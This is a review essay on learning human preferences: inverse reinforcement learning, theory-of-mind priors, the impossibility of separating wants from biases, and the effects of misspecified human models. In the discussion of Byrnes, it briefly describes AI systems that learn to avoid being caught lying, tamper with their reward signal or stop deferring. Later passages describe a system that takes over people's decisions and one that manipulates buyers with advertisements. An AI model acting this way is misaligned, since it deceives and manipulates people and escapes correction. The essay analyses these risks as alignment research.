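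Byrnes thinks that human social instincts, unlike most AI rewards, can reward or punish a person for a thought. Someone who believes that a distant friend is suffering feels bad even though nobody is watching. A typical AI reward depends only on visible behaviour, so a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught, and he expects a capable system to learn only to avoid getting caught. He hypothesises that the human brain learns to recognise other people while they are physically present, then applies what it has learned to thoughts about absent people without updating it on those occasions. If it did update then, people would gradually learn that an absent friend's pain has no consequences for them.

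This is a sketch of a mechanism, and Byrnes says it needs much more experimental data. It doesn't yet give engineers a reward function to use. In the comments on his proposal, he conceded that even the idea that the brain does reinforcement learning is controversial, and that much depends on how broadly one defines the term.

Another commenter asked how Byrnes's work related to inverse reinforcement learning. Byrnes tentatively replied that he didn't think that approach was progress on the problems that worry him. A system that learns its own model of the world would first have to identify which part of that model is a person, or what the person wants. It might tamper with its own reward signal. Once it had learned all it expected to learn about what someone wants, it would have no further reason to defer to them. He also doubted that copying what one person wants at the moment would do much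 to make a superintelligent system safe.

Others suggested alternatives. One proposed searching for good reward functions in simulated societies of agents, and Byrnes repeated his fear that every reward function in the search might be bad. Another recommended designing goals that leave an AI willing to be shut down, an approach that isn't based on how brains work. Byrnes replied that such proposals describe in words what an AI should want, whereas a reward function has to be code that runs. His own programme has the same problem, since nobody has written compassion as code.

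### How people work out what others want

People can often tell what someone wants after seeing a single action. The assumptions they use to do this might also serve as a prior for a machine. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) propose that an observer assumes others plan more or less rationally, then uses Bayes' rule to infer their goals from their actions. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same calculation, but here it is a theory of the observer's mind.

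To test it, they showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a small maze with three marked goals. The cover story was that the dots were intelligent aliens. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and people rated how likely each goal was. The researchers compared these ratings with four models, which differed in their assumptions about goals:

- The alien has one goal and keeps it.
- The alien has one goal at a time but may change its mind.
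- The alien may stop somewhere else on the way to its final goal.
- The alien's goal is whatever it last moved towards.

The model that allowed changes of mind fitted best, with a beta of 2 and a 25% chance of a change after each step. People also considered what the alien could have done. When the alien went around a wall that had a gap in it, they gave less weight to the goal for which the gap was a shortcut. The model's fit suggests that people expect goals to last but not forever, and a designer could build that expectation into a prior. The experiment didn't test which goals people tend to have, because the researchers marked the goals on the map.

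*The naïve utility calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) goes a little further, proposing that even young children assume people choose whatever gives them the most reward after subtracting the cost of getting it. In one experiment, five-year-olds watched a puppet choose between crackers and cookies. It took the crackers when both were equally far away and the cookies when those were closer. The children said the puppet preferred crackers, though counting its choices would suggest it liked both equally.

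Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Suppose the puppet likes crackers more by 1, likes both equally or likes cookies more by 1, and that the three possibilities start out equally likely. Beta is 2, and walking to the crackers in the second choice costs an extra 2. If the puppet likes crackers more by 1, going for the cookies then leaves it 1 better off, so it does so with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88. Repeating this for each possibility gives:

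| The puppet prefers | Chance of choosing crackers at equal distance | Chance of choosing the closer cookies | Both | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crackers | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 56% |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 35% |
| Cookies | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 9% |

The last column is each number in the "Both" column divided by that column's sum. An observer who ignored the effort of walking would instead assign a 54% probability to the puppet having no preference.

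The conclusion depends on the assumption that walking is a cost. If the puppet enjoyed the extra walk as much as it dislikes walking in the table, the same two choices would make a preference for cookies 56% likely. Behaviour alone can't rule this out. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues accept that any behaviour can have several explanations of this kind. They think people solve the problem by assuming that actions are costly and outcomes are rewarding, unless that assumption can't explain what someone does. This modest prior about what people want is enough to determine the answer here.

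Children can use the same reasoning to infer how hard an action is for someone. The researchers showed them one puppet that preferred crackers to cookies and another that liked both equally. The crackers were on a high box and the cookies on a low one, and both puppets took the cookies. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children chose the one that preferred crackers.

This source of a prior about what people want has produced more working models than any other. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to infer whether one agent is trying to help or hinder another. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) applied similar methods to a test of infants' intuitions about other people. According to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, inverse planning models can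 closely match the beliefs, preferences, rewards and costs that observers infer.

However, these models are mostly accurate about how observers understand other people, and observers can be wrong. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues stress that the naive utility calculus describes how people think others act, not how others actually act. They compare it to intuitive physics, which is wrong in general but good enough for catching a ball. The calculus may also leave out some things people want. *Better Together* considers whether 14-month-old infants expect others to prefer cooperating even when they gain nothing from it. If infants do expect this, the calculus would need an additional reward for cooperation itself.

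### Wants that explain other wants

People never reveal most of what they want. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in his bedroom, a preference he has never had occasion to show. The value generalisation problem, as he calls it, is to predict such preferences from the few that people reveal. His solution relies on the idea that most wants serve other wants, so anyone who knows that a person values their health can infer that the person doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom.

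The usual reward function doesn't record these connections. If Miriam gets a flu vaccination, a system may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when what she wants is to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx therefore calculates the value of an outcome in two parts:

value of an outcome = its value in itself + the difference it makes to other things the person values

The second part uses the person's own beliefs about what causes what. Suppose flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and she believes that vaccination reduces her risk from 10% to 4%. The lower risk is worth 6. If the sore arm is worth −1, vaccination is worth 5. If she learns that she is already immune, vaccination makes no difference to her risk and its value falls to −1. A system that had recorded vaccination as rewarding in itself would still book an appointment for her.

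The inference also works in reverse. If Miriam gets vaccinated and believes that vaccines prevent flu, she probably wants to avoid flu. A system could then predict what she thinks of other ways to avoid it. De Font-Reaulx argues that a system could in this way predict people's attitudes even to unprecedented catastrophes, where there is no earlier behaviour to learn from.

His paper offers an argument and a formula but no working system. The formula takes a person's basic values and beliefs as inputs, and getting those is much of the problem. He also dismisses purely statistical methods quickly. A language model trained on enough text would probably predict that people don't want scorpions in their bedrooms, without any explicit record of why. The case for representing the reasons is stronger when a want depends on one person's unusual beliefs, when the situation is new, or when someone needs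 to check why the system made its prediction.

### Shared values with personal weights

A different kind of structure separates what a value means from how much each person cares about it. In Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, everyone shares the same measure of each value, and individuals differ only in the weights they give them. In their example, a driver chooses between a short route through a congested city centre and a slightly slower highway that uses less fuel. This driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability:

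| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total (2 × efficiency + sustainability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The highway has the higher total even though it scores worse on the value the driver cares about more. The measures therefore have to capture how large the differences are, not just which route is better. If the system learned an efficiency score of −2.4 for the highway, it would still rank the routes correctly on each value, but the highway's total would fall to −6.0 and the system would predict the wrong choice.

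For this reason, the method learns the measures from experts who say which of two routes is better and by how much. It then learns each person's weights from their behaviour by inverse reinforcement learning. Because the meanings are already fixed, it only has to learn a few numbers for each new person. The researchers tested the, system in two simulated settings. In one, a firefighter balances professionalism against saving people at all costs. In the other, drivers who care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency cross a network of 714 road segments based on part of Shanghai.

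The simulated agents already behaved as the model assumes, so these tests can't show that real people do. The method also needs a list of values. Psychology offers several, including Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values and Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations, but the two test settings used values chosen to suit the task. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues recognise that people may not agree on what a value means. Some take fairness to mean a balance of give and take, while others take it to mean an equal division of the work. A single shared measure would treat this disagreement as a difference in how much people care about fairness.

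Hierarchical models let a system learn about a group and an individual together. In 2017 Max Kleiman-Weiner, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum used one to explain how children learn morality from a few examples. In their model, a person's moral views depend partly on how much weight they give to the welfare of others, such as family members or strangers. The learner assumes that people in a group have similar weights, and estimates the group's typical weights as it learns about its members.

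Suppose the learner has found that people in a group give a stranger's welfare an average weight of 0.5 relative to their own, with a standard deviation of 0.1. One action by a new member suggests a weight of 0.9, with a standard error of 0.2. If the weights and the measurement error both follow bell curves, the learner's best estimate for the new member is 0.58. If the group varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.4, the estimate would be 0.82. The learner can therefore use data on other people to set the strength of its prior on a new person, so the designer doesn't have to guess it. The designer still decides which people count as a group and which kinds of weight exist.

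### Disputed findings, different cultures and unwelcome drives

A prior from psychology can be only as reliable as the findings it is based on. Sarma and colleagues say a key obstacle to their programme is the widespread concern about whether findings in biology and psychology can be reproduced, so they collected suggestions for studies that other researchers should replicate before anyone builds on them. With enough data, a learner can recover from a mildly wrong prior, but advocates want the prior mainly for situations with little or no data, where a mistake would go uncorrected.

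Values also differ between cultures, but Sarma and Hay argue that many conflicts are between people's positions rather than their underlying values. If one friend wants Indian food and the other Italian, the first may want something spicy and the second noodles, and a Thai restaurant would please both. They hope that a very capable AI could find such solutions to conflicts that people consider irreconcilable. This is possible where the underlying wants are compatible, but less promising where two cultures share the same drives and rank them differently, for instance when one expects people to put family first and the other expects officials to treat relatives like anyone else. A hierarchical model could represent both rankings by estimating a separate set of typical weights for each culture, but it couldn't determine which ranking to follow when the two cultures have to share a rule.

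A more fundamental objection is that people don't endorse everything evolution gave them. Panksepp and Biven's list includes rage, and few people would want an assistant to take their wish for revenge as seriously as their wish to look after their children. In discussing theories that derive people's biases from evolution, Armstrong and Mindermann similarly point out that human goals differ from evolution's. People sometimes even reject their own innate rewards. Byrnes gives the example of people addicted to opioids who take naltrexone, a drug that blocks the effect they crave.

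Sarma and Hay treat mammalian values as a starting point, which they expect a system to correct by observing people. But observation won't reliably correct them, because someone who gives in to a craving they wish they didn't have provides more evidence for that drive. De Font-Reaulx leaves a similar question open, which is whether an AI system should help a man get cigarettes if he smokes only because he wrongly believes it is harmless. A more accurate theory of the man's psychology would explain why he smokes, but deciding whether to help him also takes a judgement about which of his wants should count.

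## Can preferences be recovered from behaviour without assumptions?

Every approach so far assumes something about people before it sees any data. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no amount of recorded behaviour would let a general method do without such assumptions. What people do depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it, and behaviour alone can't separate the two.

### Any reward can explain any behaviour

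In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, a person's behaviour is p(R), the result of applying her planner p to her reward function R, and an AI system has to infer both p and R from that behaviour. To make this as easy as possible, they assume the system already knows what she would do in every situation, including those that have never arisen. The system would therefore learn nothing new by watching her for longer.

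Her behaviour rules out no reward function, because one possible planner ignores the reward and produces that behaviour regardless. Bayes' rule doesn't help, since the probability of her behaviour under a given reward function is an average over planners, which the system can't calculate until someone specifies how likely each planner is. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that facts about what is can't establish what ought to be without a further assumption.

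Suppose a woman always takes the left of two doors. Each of these explanations fits perfectly:

| Explanation | Reward for left | Reward for right | Planner | Better door for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has no wants, only a fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Go left, whatever the reward | Neither |
| She wants exactly what she does | 1 | 0 | Take the highest reward | Left |
| Her wants are the reverse, and she always fails | −1 | 0 | Take the lowest reward | Right |

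All three explanations predict the same behaviour, but a system built to help her would act differently under each. A friend would probably give a more ordinary explanation, perhaps that she wants lunch, both doors lead to the canteen, and she has never noticed that the right one is quicker. That explanation fits her behaviour no better than the other three.

The system can't protect her by being cautious either. Suppose it has to send her through one of the two doors, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. Its regret is the value of the better door minus the value of the one it picks, so it is at most 2. Always picking the left door could lead to a regret of 2, while tossing a coin keeps the average regret to at most 1, and no strategy guarantees a lower average.

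Armstrong and Mindermann take the general result from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever the system does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible. This is because its regret under a reward function and its regret under the negative of that function add up to the gap between the best and worst results, so one of the two must be at least half the gap.

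### Why simpler explanations don't settle it

When several theories fit the data, scientists prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of the woman's behaviour is a million bits long. If a planner and reward fit her, applying the planner to the reward also reproduces her behaviour, so a program that describes them both can't be much shorter than a million bits.

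The three odd explanations come very close to that minimum. For the fixed habit, the planner is the million-bit program and the reward is always zero. In the second explanation, the reward function runs the program and gives 1 to whatever action it outputs, and the planner chooses the action with the highest reward. The third negates that reward and has the planner choose the action with the lowest. Each needs only a few instructions beyond the program itself.

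The correct explanation also has a reversed version, in which both her wants and her planner are negated. This version predicts the same behaviour, and its program is barely different in length. A few bits can still matter, because a prior that halves the probability for every extra bit would make a program ten bits longer about a thousand times less likely. But the reversed version isn't necessarily longer, since a program that minimises a cost function can be as short as one that maximises a reward function. Which version the prior favours therefore depends on the programming language.

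Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Counting running time as well as length still leaves the odd explanations among the simplest. Penalising complicated rewards favours the fixed habit, and penalising complicated planners favours the other two. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it would allow a mixture in which she acts from habit in half of all situations and wants exactly what she does in the rest.

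Armstrong and Mindermann call these results semi-formal, partly because complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is a single character and every other explanation is extremely long. They therefore restrict the argument to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as adding a minus sign take little code, and they rely on intuition to judge how much code counts as little.

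The larger gap is that Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the correct explanation is considerably more complex than the odd ones. They can't prove it because they define a reasonable explanation as one that agrees with human judgements of rationality, and anyone who could define those judgements precisely would nearly have solved the problem. Instead, they argue that biases contain a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want has to include the size of this error for each product, and the odd explanations don't. A short post, *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, argues more generally that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does, so the extra information has to come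 from somewhere else.

This argument shows that the correct explanation is complex, but not that it is more complex than the behaviour. If people's real wants and methods of planning are among the causes of their behaviour, the shortest program for that behaviour might include both, and a search for the simplest explanation could then find them. The odd explanations would be slightly longer, since they add instructions to that program. But the shortest program might describe something like a network of neurons, with no part that is clearly the reward. I think the stronger claim, that simplicity would lead away from the truth, is still a conjecture, and the formal results show only that we can't rely on simplicity to find what someone wants.

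The same argument applies to physics, since a physicist could account for every event with an empty initial state and a single law that lists everything that happens. This doesn't make physics impossible, because physicists mainly need their theories to predict events. A system that only had to predict the woman could likewise use any of the explanations in the table. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes attributing wants to people in order to predict them from doing so in order to satisfy those wants. Only the second purpose requires the right division between wants and mistakes.

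Looking inside the person might provide more evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the other two tens, and she calls. She may want money and have inferred from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the better hand. If we could read her decision procedure, we could see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner. But we would still have to know what each part of the procedure represents, which is much harder with a brain than with a program whose variables have descriptive names.

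### An ambiguity that more environments can reduce

Inverse reinforcement learning also has a milder problem, which exists even if the planner is known. Suppose we know that the woman plans perfectly. If only the left door leads to the canteen, we still can't tell whether she likes the canteen or the door.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the general form of this ambiguity. Behaviour determines a reward function only up to a "potential", a number assigned to every situation. Suppose the potential is 0 at the entrance, 4 in the corridor and 10 in the canteen, and each move earns the difference between where it ends and where it starts. Going straight to the canteen earns 10, and going through the corridor earns 4 and then 6. Without discounting, every route from the entrance to the canteen earns the same 10 extra points, so adding them to the reward never changes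 which route is best.

Changing the environment can reveal the difference. If builders move the canteen behind the right door and she starts going right, she wanted the canteen. Earlier work showed that as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve this kind of ambiguity. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose the environments. Their method first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn, then in whichever one should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It learned an equally transferable reward from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that the comparison methods needed. This would be useful in a robotics laboratory, where it is easy to change an object's weight or friction but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's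 time.

The guarantees assume that the expert is noisily rational with a known beta and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the expert falls short of that standard of rationality, the guarantees include an extra error proportional to the shortfall. Moving the canteen therefore helps only after someone has chosen a planner. If the woman switches doors, all three odd explanations still work. The first can be revised to say that she habitually goes left in the old building and right in the new one, and the rewards in the other two can be changed to match.

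Sometimes no new environment is available. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from the feasible set, which contains every reward function consistent with the feedback. Most methods pick an arbitrary member of this set and treat it as the truth. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the answer with the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose we know from the feedback only that one route is between 1 unit worse and 5 units better than another. An arbitrary pick could be wrong by as much as 6 units, but an estimate of 2 units better is wrong by at most 3. They call the remaining worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task, and a designer can use it to decide whether to collect more feedback before acting.

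If the designer assumes nothing about the planner in the two-door example, the uninformativeness is 1, which is the regret from tossing a coin. Watching the woman does not change this. The feasible set shrinks only if the designer assumes something about her, for instance that her choice is the best one or within a certain distance of the best.

Experimenting on a person can reveal more than watching them. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider an observer who sees which options someone chooses but not the outcomes. Suppose an option works 40% of the time, but a biased user overlooks half of its successes. She will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose option works 20% of the time, so the observer can only guess which of the two she is.

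The observer could then make an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user learns from the failures and stops choosing it. A user with strong confirmation bias who is already confident in the option tends to see the failures as successes, so she keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of failures can distinguish these two users with as little error as desired. The test doesn't work on the user who overlooks successes, because she sees the failures just as an unbiased user would.

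This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the observer only has to distinguish two planners and knows how both work. The result is still encouraging for designers with a short list of likely biases. But they would need a good reason to deliberately make things go wrong for people, even though Biechy and colleagues also describe a version that never forces a user's choice.

### Three ways to supply the missing assumption

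Critics can point out that people work out what others want all the time, and often agree. The five-year-olds in Jara-Ettinger and colleagues' study did it by assuming that people avoid unnecessary walking. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which wants are likely and what counts as approximately rational.

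An AI system could copy these assumptions. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that a system that understands human concepts might need only a collection of psychology research and an instruction to treat it as roughly true. Language models make this more plausible, since their training text is full of people explaining one another's mistakes. But the system would then be relying on people's judgements, and treating those judgements as correct is itself a normative assumption.

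People agree less about how to interpret behaviour in harder cases. In the Allais paradox, many people choose a certain $1 million over a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but choose a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. Expected utility theory rules out this combination, because adding an 89% chance of $1 million to both options in the second pair produces the first pair. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Other studies found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Shared assumptions may therefore be enough for a household robot, but a system that gives financial advice would sometimes have to choose between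 assumptions that people disagree about.

Another reply is to ask people what they want, but speaking is also behaviour. If the woman says that she was looking for the quickest way to lunch, that adds nothing new, because the system's data already include everything she would say. Someone with reversed wants who always fails to satisfy them would also fail when asking for help. Her words are evidence of what she wants only if we assume that she is usually sincere and usually knows her own mind.

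Most of us would accept that assumption, and it excludes many strange explanations. How far to trust it depends on the question. Morris and colleagues found that people can report fairly accurately how much listed attributes matter to them, but Wu's participants defended choices they hadn't made. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the order of questions can change what people say about their values, and that people fail to see some of their own biases. Statements are therefore most useful when they are combined with choices and both are treated as fallible.

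The third reply is that a weak assumption may be enough. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume only a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour. They keep the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within the limit set for that demonstrator, so adding a demonstrator can only shrink this set of functions or leave it unchanged. With sufficiently varied demonstrators, this can recover the rewards that make the ideal behaviour optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to it.

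Suppose the rewards for the two doors are non-negative and add up to 1, and we assume that the woman's choice falls short of the best available reward by at most 0.2. If her wants were reversed, the left door would be worth 0 and the right door 1, so she would fall short by 1. The assumption excludes this explanation. It allows the one in which she wants exactly what she chooses, but it also allows equal rewards of 0.5, because neither choice would then fall short. Kim and colleagues recognise that such uninformative rewards always remain feasible, and they use further criteria to choose among the candidates.

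The designer also has to supply the limits on how far the woman's choice can fall short of the best option. If the right door is really worth 0.7 to her and the left 0.3, she falls short by 0.4 when she chooses the left, so a limit of 0.2 would rule out the true values. The designer can't work out the right limit from her behaviour, because how far she falls short depends on what she wants.

Weaker assumptions also support weaker conclusions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes only that a person's average shortfall disappears as she learns. An observer can then generally identify only her preferred action in each situation. If she ends up always ordering tea, we know she prefers it to coffee and water, but not which of those she would want if the tea ran out. If she were noisily rational, her choices would reveal more, because she would sometimes order the other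 drinks, and her second choice more often than her third. But to follow that rule exactly, she would have to know precisely how much she likes each drink.

Economists have reached similar conclusions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour doesn't determine people's rewards and beliefs without further restrictions, and that economists and machine learning researchers add different restrictions because they have different goals. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) emphasise that once such assumptions are in place, choices can reveal both preferences and mistakes. For example, suppose someone can win $10 by predicting a fair coin, and after a run of heads she pays $1 to bet on tails rather than heads. If we assume that she cares only about the money, she must mistakenly think tails has at least a 55% chance. If she might enjoy betting on tails, the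 same choice doesn't reveal a mistake.

None of the three replies removes the need for an assumption, but they show that a modest one can exclude most of the absurd explanations. Ordinary reward models already make such an assumption. Bradley-Terry, with a positive beta, assumes that people are more likely to choose what they want, which rules out the possibility that they systematically choose the opposite. The positions therefore differ on how much to assume, and the difficult cases are those in which several sensible explanations remain.

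### Is loss aversion a mistake or a preference?

Suppose someone turns down a coin toss that would win her $150 or lose her $100, a bet that gains $25 on average. Losing $100 may be as bad for her as winning $225 would be good, in which case an assistant that manages her money should also refuse. Or she may value every dollar equally but overreact to the word "lose", in which case the assistant should accept. If both explanations use the same formula for her choices, no record of the bets she takes can distinguish them. The data therefore can't settle whether to remove such distortions, as Horter and colleagues try to do, or to build loss aversion into training, as *KTO* does.

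There is a good case that she is making a mistake. If she refuses a hundred such bets one at a time, she gives up $2,500 on average, when taking them all would have carried less than a 2% chance of losing money overall. Even someone who hates losses as much as she does should want the whole series. Her mistake may therefore be considering each bet alone, rather than disliking losses. Describing the same outcome differently can also shift her reference point and change her choice.

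Losing money may hurt more than winning it pleases, and someone can reasonably want to avoid that feeling. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the common practice of treating departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and then reconstructing what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. This practice assumes that each person has an inner rational agent with hidden preferences. If there is no such agent, an assistant that corrects someone's choices replaces their preferences with ones derived from a theory.

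Reck and Seibold (2026), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, show how to choose a policy without first settling whether reference dependence is a bias. They separate the policy's effects into parts, and which parts count depends on that judgement. They apply this to German workers, for whom the official retirement age acts as a reference point, and find that small increases in that age improve welfare but financial incentives to retire later have ambiguous effects. In an earlier version of the paper, they say that the effects of price changes depend strongly on the normative judgement. An AI system could make a similar comparison and ask the user only when treating her loss aversion as a bias would change what it does.

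One possible test for a mistake is whether the person would choose differently with better information. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, describe mistakes as actions people wouldn't take if they could fully assess the consequences. If the woman sees the odds for a hundred bets and accepts them, her earlier refusals were mistakes by her own standard. If she still turns down a single bet because losing would ruin her evening, that looks like a preference. The test is less useful for temptation, because someone who stops for donuts on the way to lunch may already know the consequences. For these cases, *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* proposes asking whether people identify with the preference they acted on. This would distinguish a smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes from one who is happy to smoke, even if they buy the same number of packs.

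The charge of paternalism is strongest when a system acts on its own answer without asking. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the goal of satisfying people's wants creates an incentive to do this. If a person isn't fully rational, a system that knows what she wants can get her more of it by making her decisions for her. Their model can't represent the value of deciding for oneself, so nothing in it counts against taking control. A designer could add that value to the reward, but would have to decide how much it is worth.

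Taking every choice at face value has risks too. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they like the products. Such a system never overrules anyone, but it changes people's behaviour and then treats that behaviour as their preference. For the coin toss, an assistant could show the woman the odds for one bet and for a hundred, then let her choose. It would still have to decide whether to describe refusing as avoiding a loss or as giving up a gain, and that wording can change a loss-averse person's choice.

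## What does a wrong assumption about people cost?

Even if a designer accepts that some human model is necessary, they won't find an exact one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how wants lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science. They ask whether a mostly accurate human model is enough to infer a mostly accurate reward. If a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the reward, advances in psychology might not help until they make the model exact.

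### A tiny error with a large effect

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a slight error in the assumed model of a person can be enough to make the inferred reward wrong. Its example amounts to someone setting a dial anywhere between 0 and 1. A number θ (theta) describes what she wants, with values near 0 meaning she prefers low settings and values near 1 meaning she prefers high ones. She sets the dial to 1, so a system that assumes noisy rationality concludes that θ is near 1.

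Suppose the system is right about her except for one quirk. When θ is below 0.001, she is about a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting in a very narrow band around 1. If the band is a trillionth of the dial wide, fewer than one in a thousand of her choices fall in it, so the model describes her behaviour almost perfectly. But when a choice does fall in the band, θ may be close to 0, and then the system's estimate is about as wrong as it can be.

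The theorem covers any task with continuous actions, any human model and any set of demonstrations. In every case, a person could differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and still cause a squared error in the learned reward of more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues doubt that this would happen in practice, because the quirk has to occur exactly where the demonstrations fall. If the woman set the dial twice, the chance of both settings landing in the band would be less than one in a million.

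### When a better human model guarantees a better reward

Hong and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which needs two conditions. The first is that the data single out one reward function. The second, strong log-concavity, concerns how the probability of an action changes with the reward. On a graph of the logarithm of that probability, the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. It can rise to a peak and then fall, but it can't fall and then rise again. If making chocolate more rewarding makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, making it more rewarding still can't bring vanilla back. Both the person and the human model have to meet this condition. Then

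average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × divergence between the person and the human model

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their action probabilities, averaged over the situations the person meets. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.1, the squared error is at most 0.4, so the error is at most about 0.63. To halve the limit on the error, the designer has to reduce the divergence to a quarter of its value, because the formula limits the squared error.

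The first condition rarely holds exactly, because many rewards usually fit the same behaviour. Hong and colleagues assume it to study errors in the human model separately. The condition is most realistic when the designer has already reduced the reward to a few unknown numbers.

The second condition is plausible for a single choice between two options, but c can be very small. Suppose the difference in reward between the options is the unknown number, and the person follows the Bradley-Terry model with a beta of 1. The curve then bends by p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better option. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%, so the guarantee is about 25 times weaker at 99%.

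Planning can violate the condition, as Hong and colleagues show with a counterexample in a three-by-three grid. Suppose going up leads to the better of two prizes, worth θ and 10 − θ, while another direction leads to a prize worth 6. Going up is better when θ is below 4 or above 6, and worse in between. A person who acts this way is being perfectly reasonable. The same thing can happen whenever one action serves two different goals, so the guarantee is much less dependable for behaviour over many steps than for single choices.

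The researchers then tested whether reward error grows steadily in practice. In three small mazes, simulated agents either underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about later rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the agents either misjudged the engine's power or hadn't finished learning to play. The system assumed near-optimal behaviour in every case. Its reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence, without sudden jumps.

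The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. Many failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A policy trained to imitate these people stood in for the true human, and the human models were mixtures of this policy and a near-optimal one. The more the mixture resembled the people, the more accurately the system inferred where they were trying to land.

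These results are encouraging, but the unknown reward in each test was a single number, and the human models improved by moving straight towards the truth. Psychologists improve their models less evenly, for example by adding one bias correctly while leaving out another that partly cancels it. The experiments don't show that such a step would always improve the inferred reward.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

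Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors each standard human model can tolerate when data are unlimited. They apply two tests to a learned reward. The weaker test requires it to have the same best behaviour as the true reward, and the stronger test requires it to rank every possible way of behaving in the same order. Besides perfect planning and noisy rationality, they study maximum causal entropy, a model in which the person also gets a bonus for acting unpredictably.

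| Human model | Errors that preserve the best behaviour | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect planning | None | None, and even a correct model can't recover the ranking |
| Noisy rationality | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best one most often | Only a wrong beta |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on unpredictability |

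Suppose soup is worth 2 to someone, salad 1 and a sandwich 0. She chooses soup 50% of the time, a sandwich 30% and salad 20%, perhaps because the sandwiches are next to the till. A system that assumes noisy rationality will correctly learn that she likes soup best, but wrongly learn that she prefers sandwiches to salad. The mistake matters only when the soup runs out, because the system would then choose a sandwich for her over the salad she values more.

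The middle row supports Shah's view that noisy rationality is a reasonable default, but it also shows that this default fails when temptation makes someone choose the worse option most of the time.

A wrong beta is tolerable only when data is unlimited and the true beta is constant, because the error then just rescales the reward. Overestimating beta is harmful when there are few choices to learn from, and no single beta is right if attention varies between comparisons, as in Xing's example.

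### Errors about patience and about the world

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that none of the three models is robust to even a tiny error in the discount factor or in the assumption about what actions lead to. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all behaviour identically. No matter how small the error in the discount factor, the distance between the learned and the true reward can be as large as 0.5, which they consider very large.

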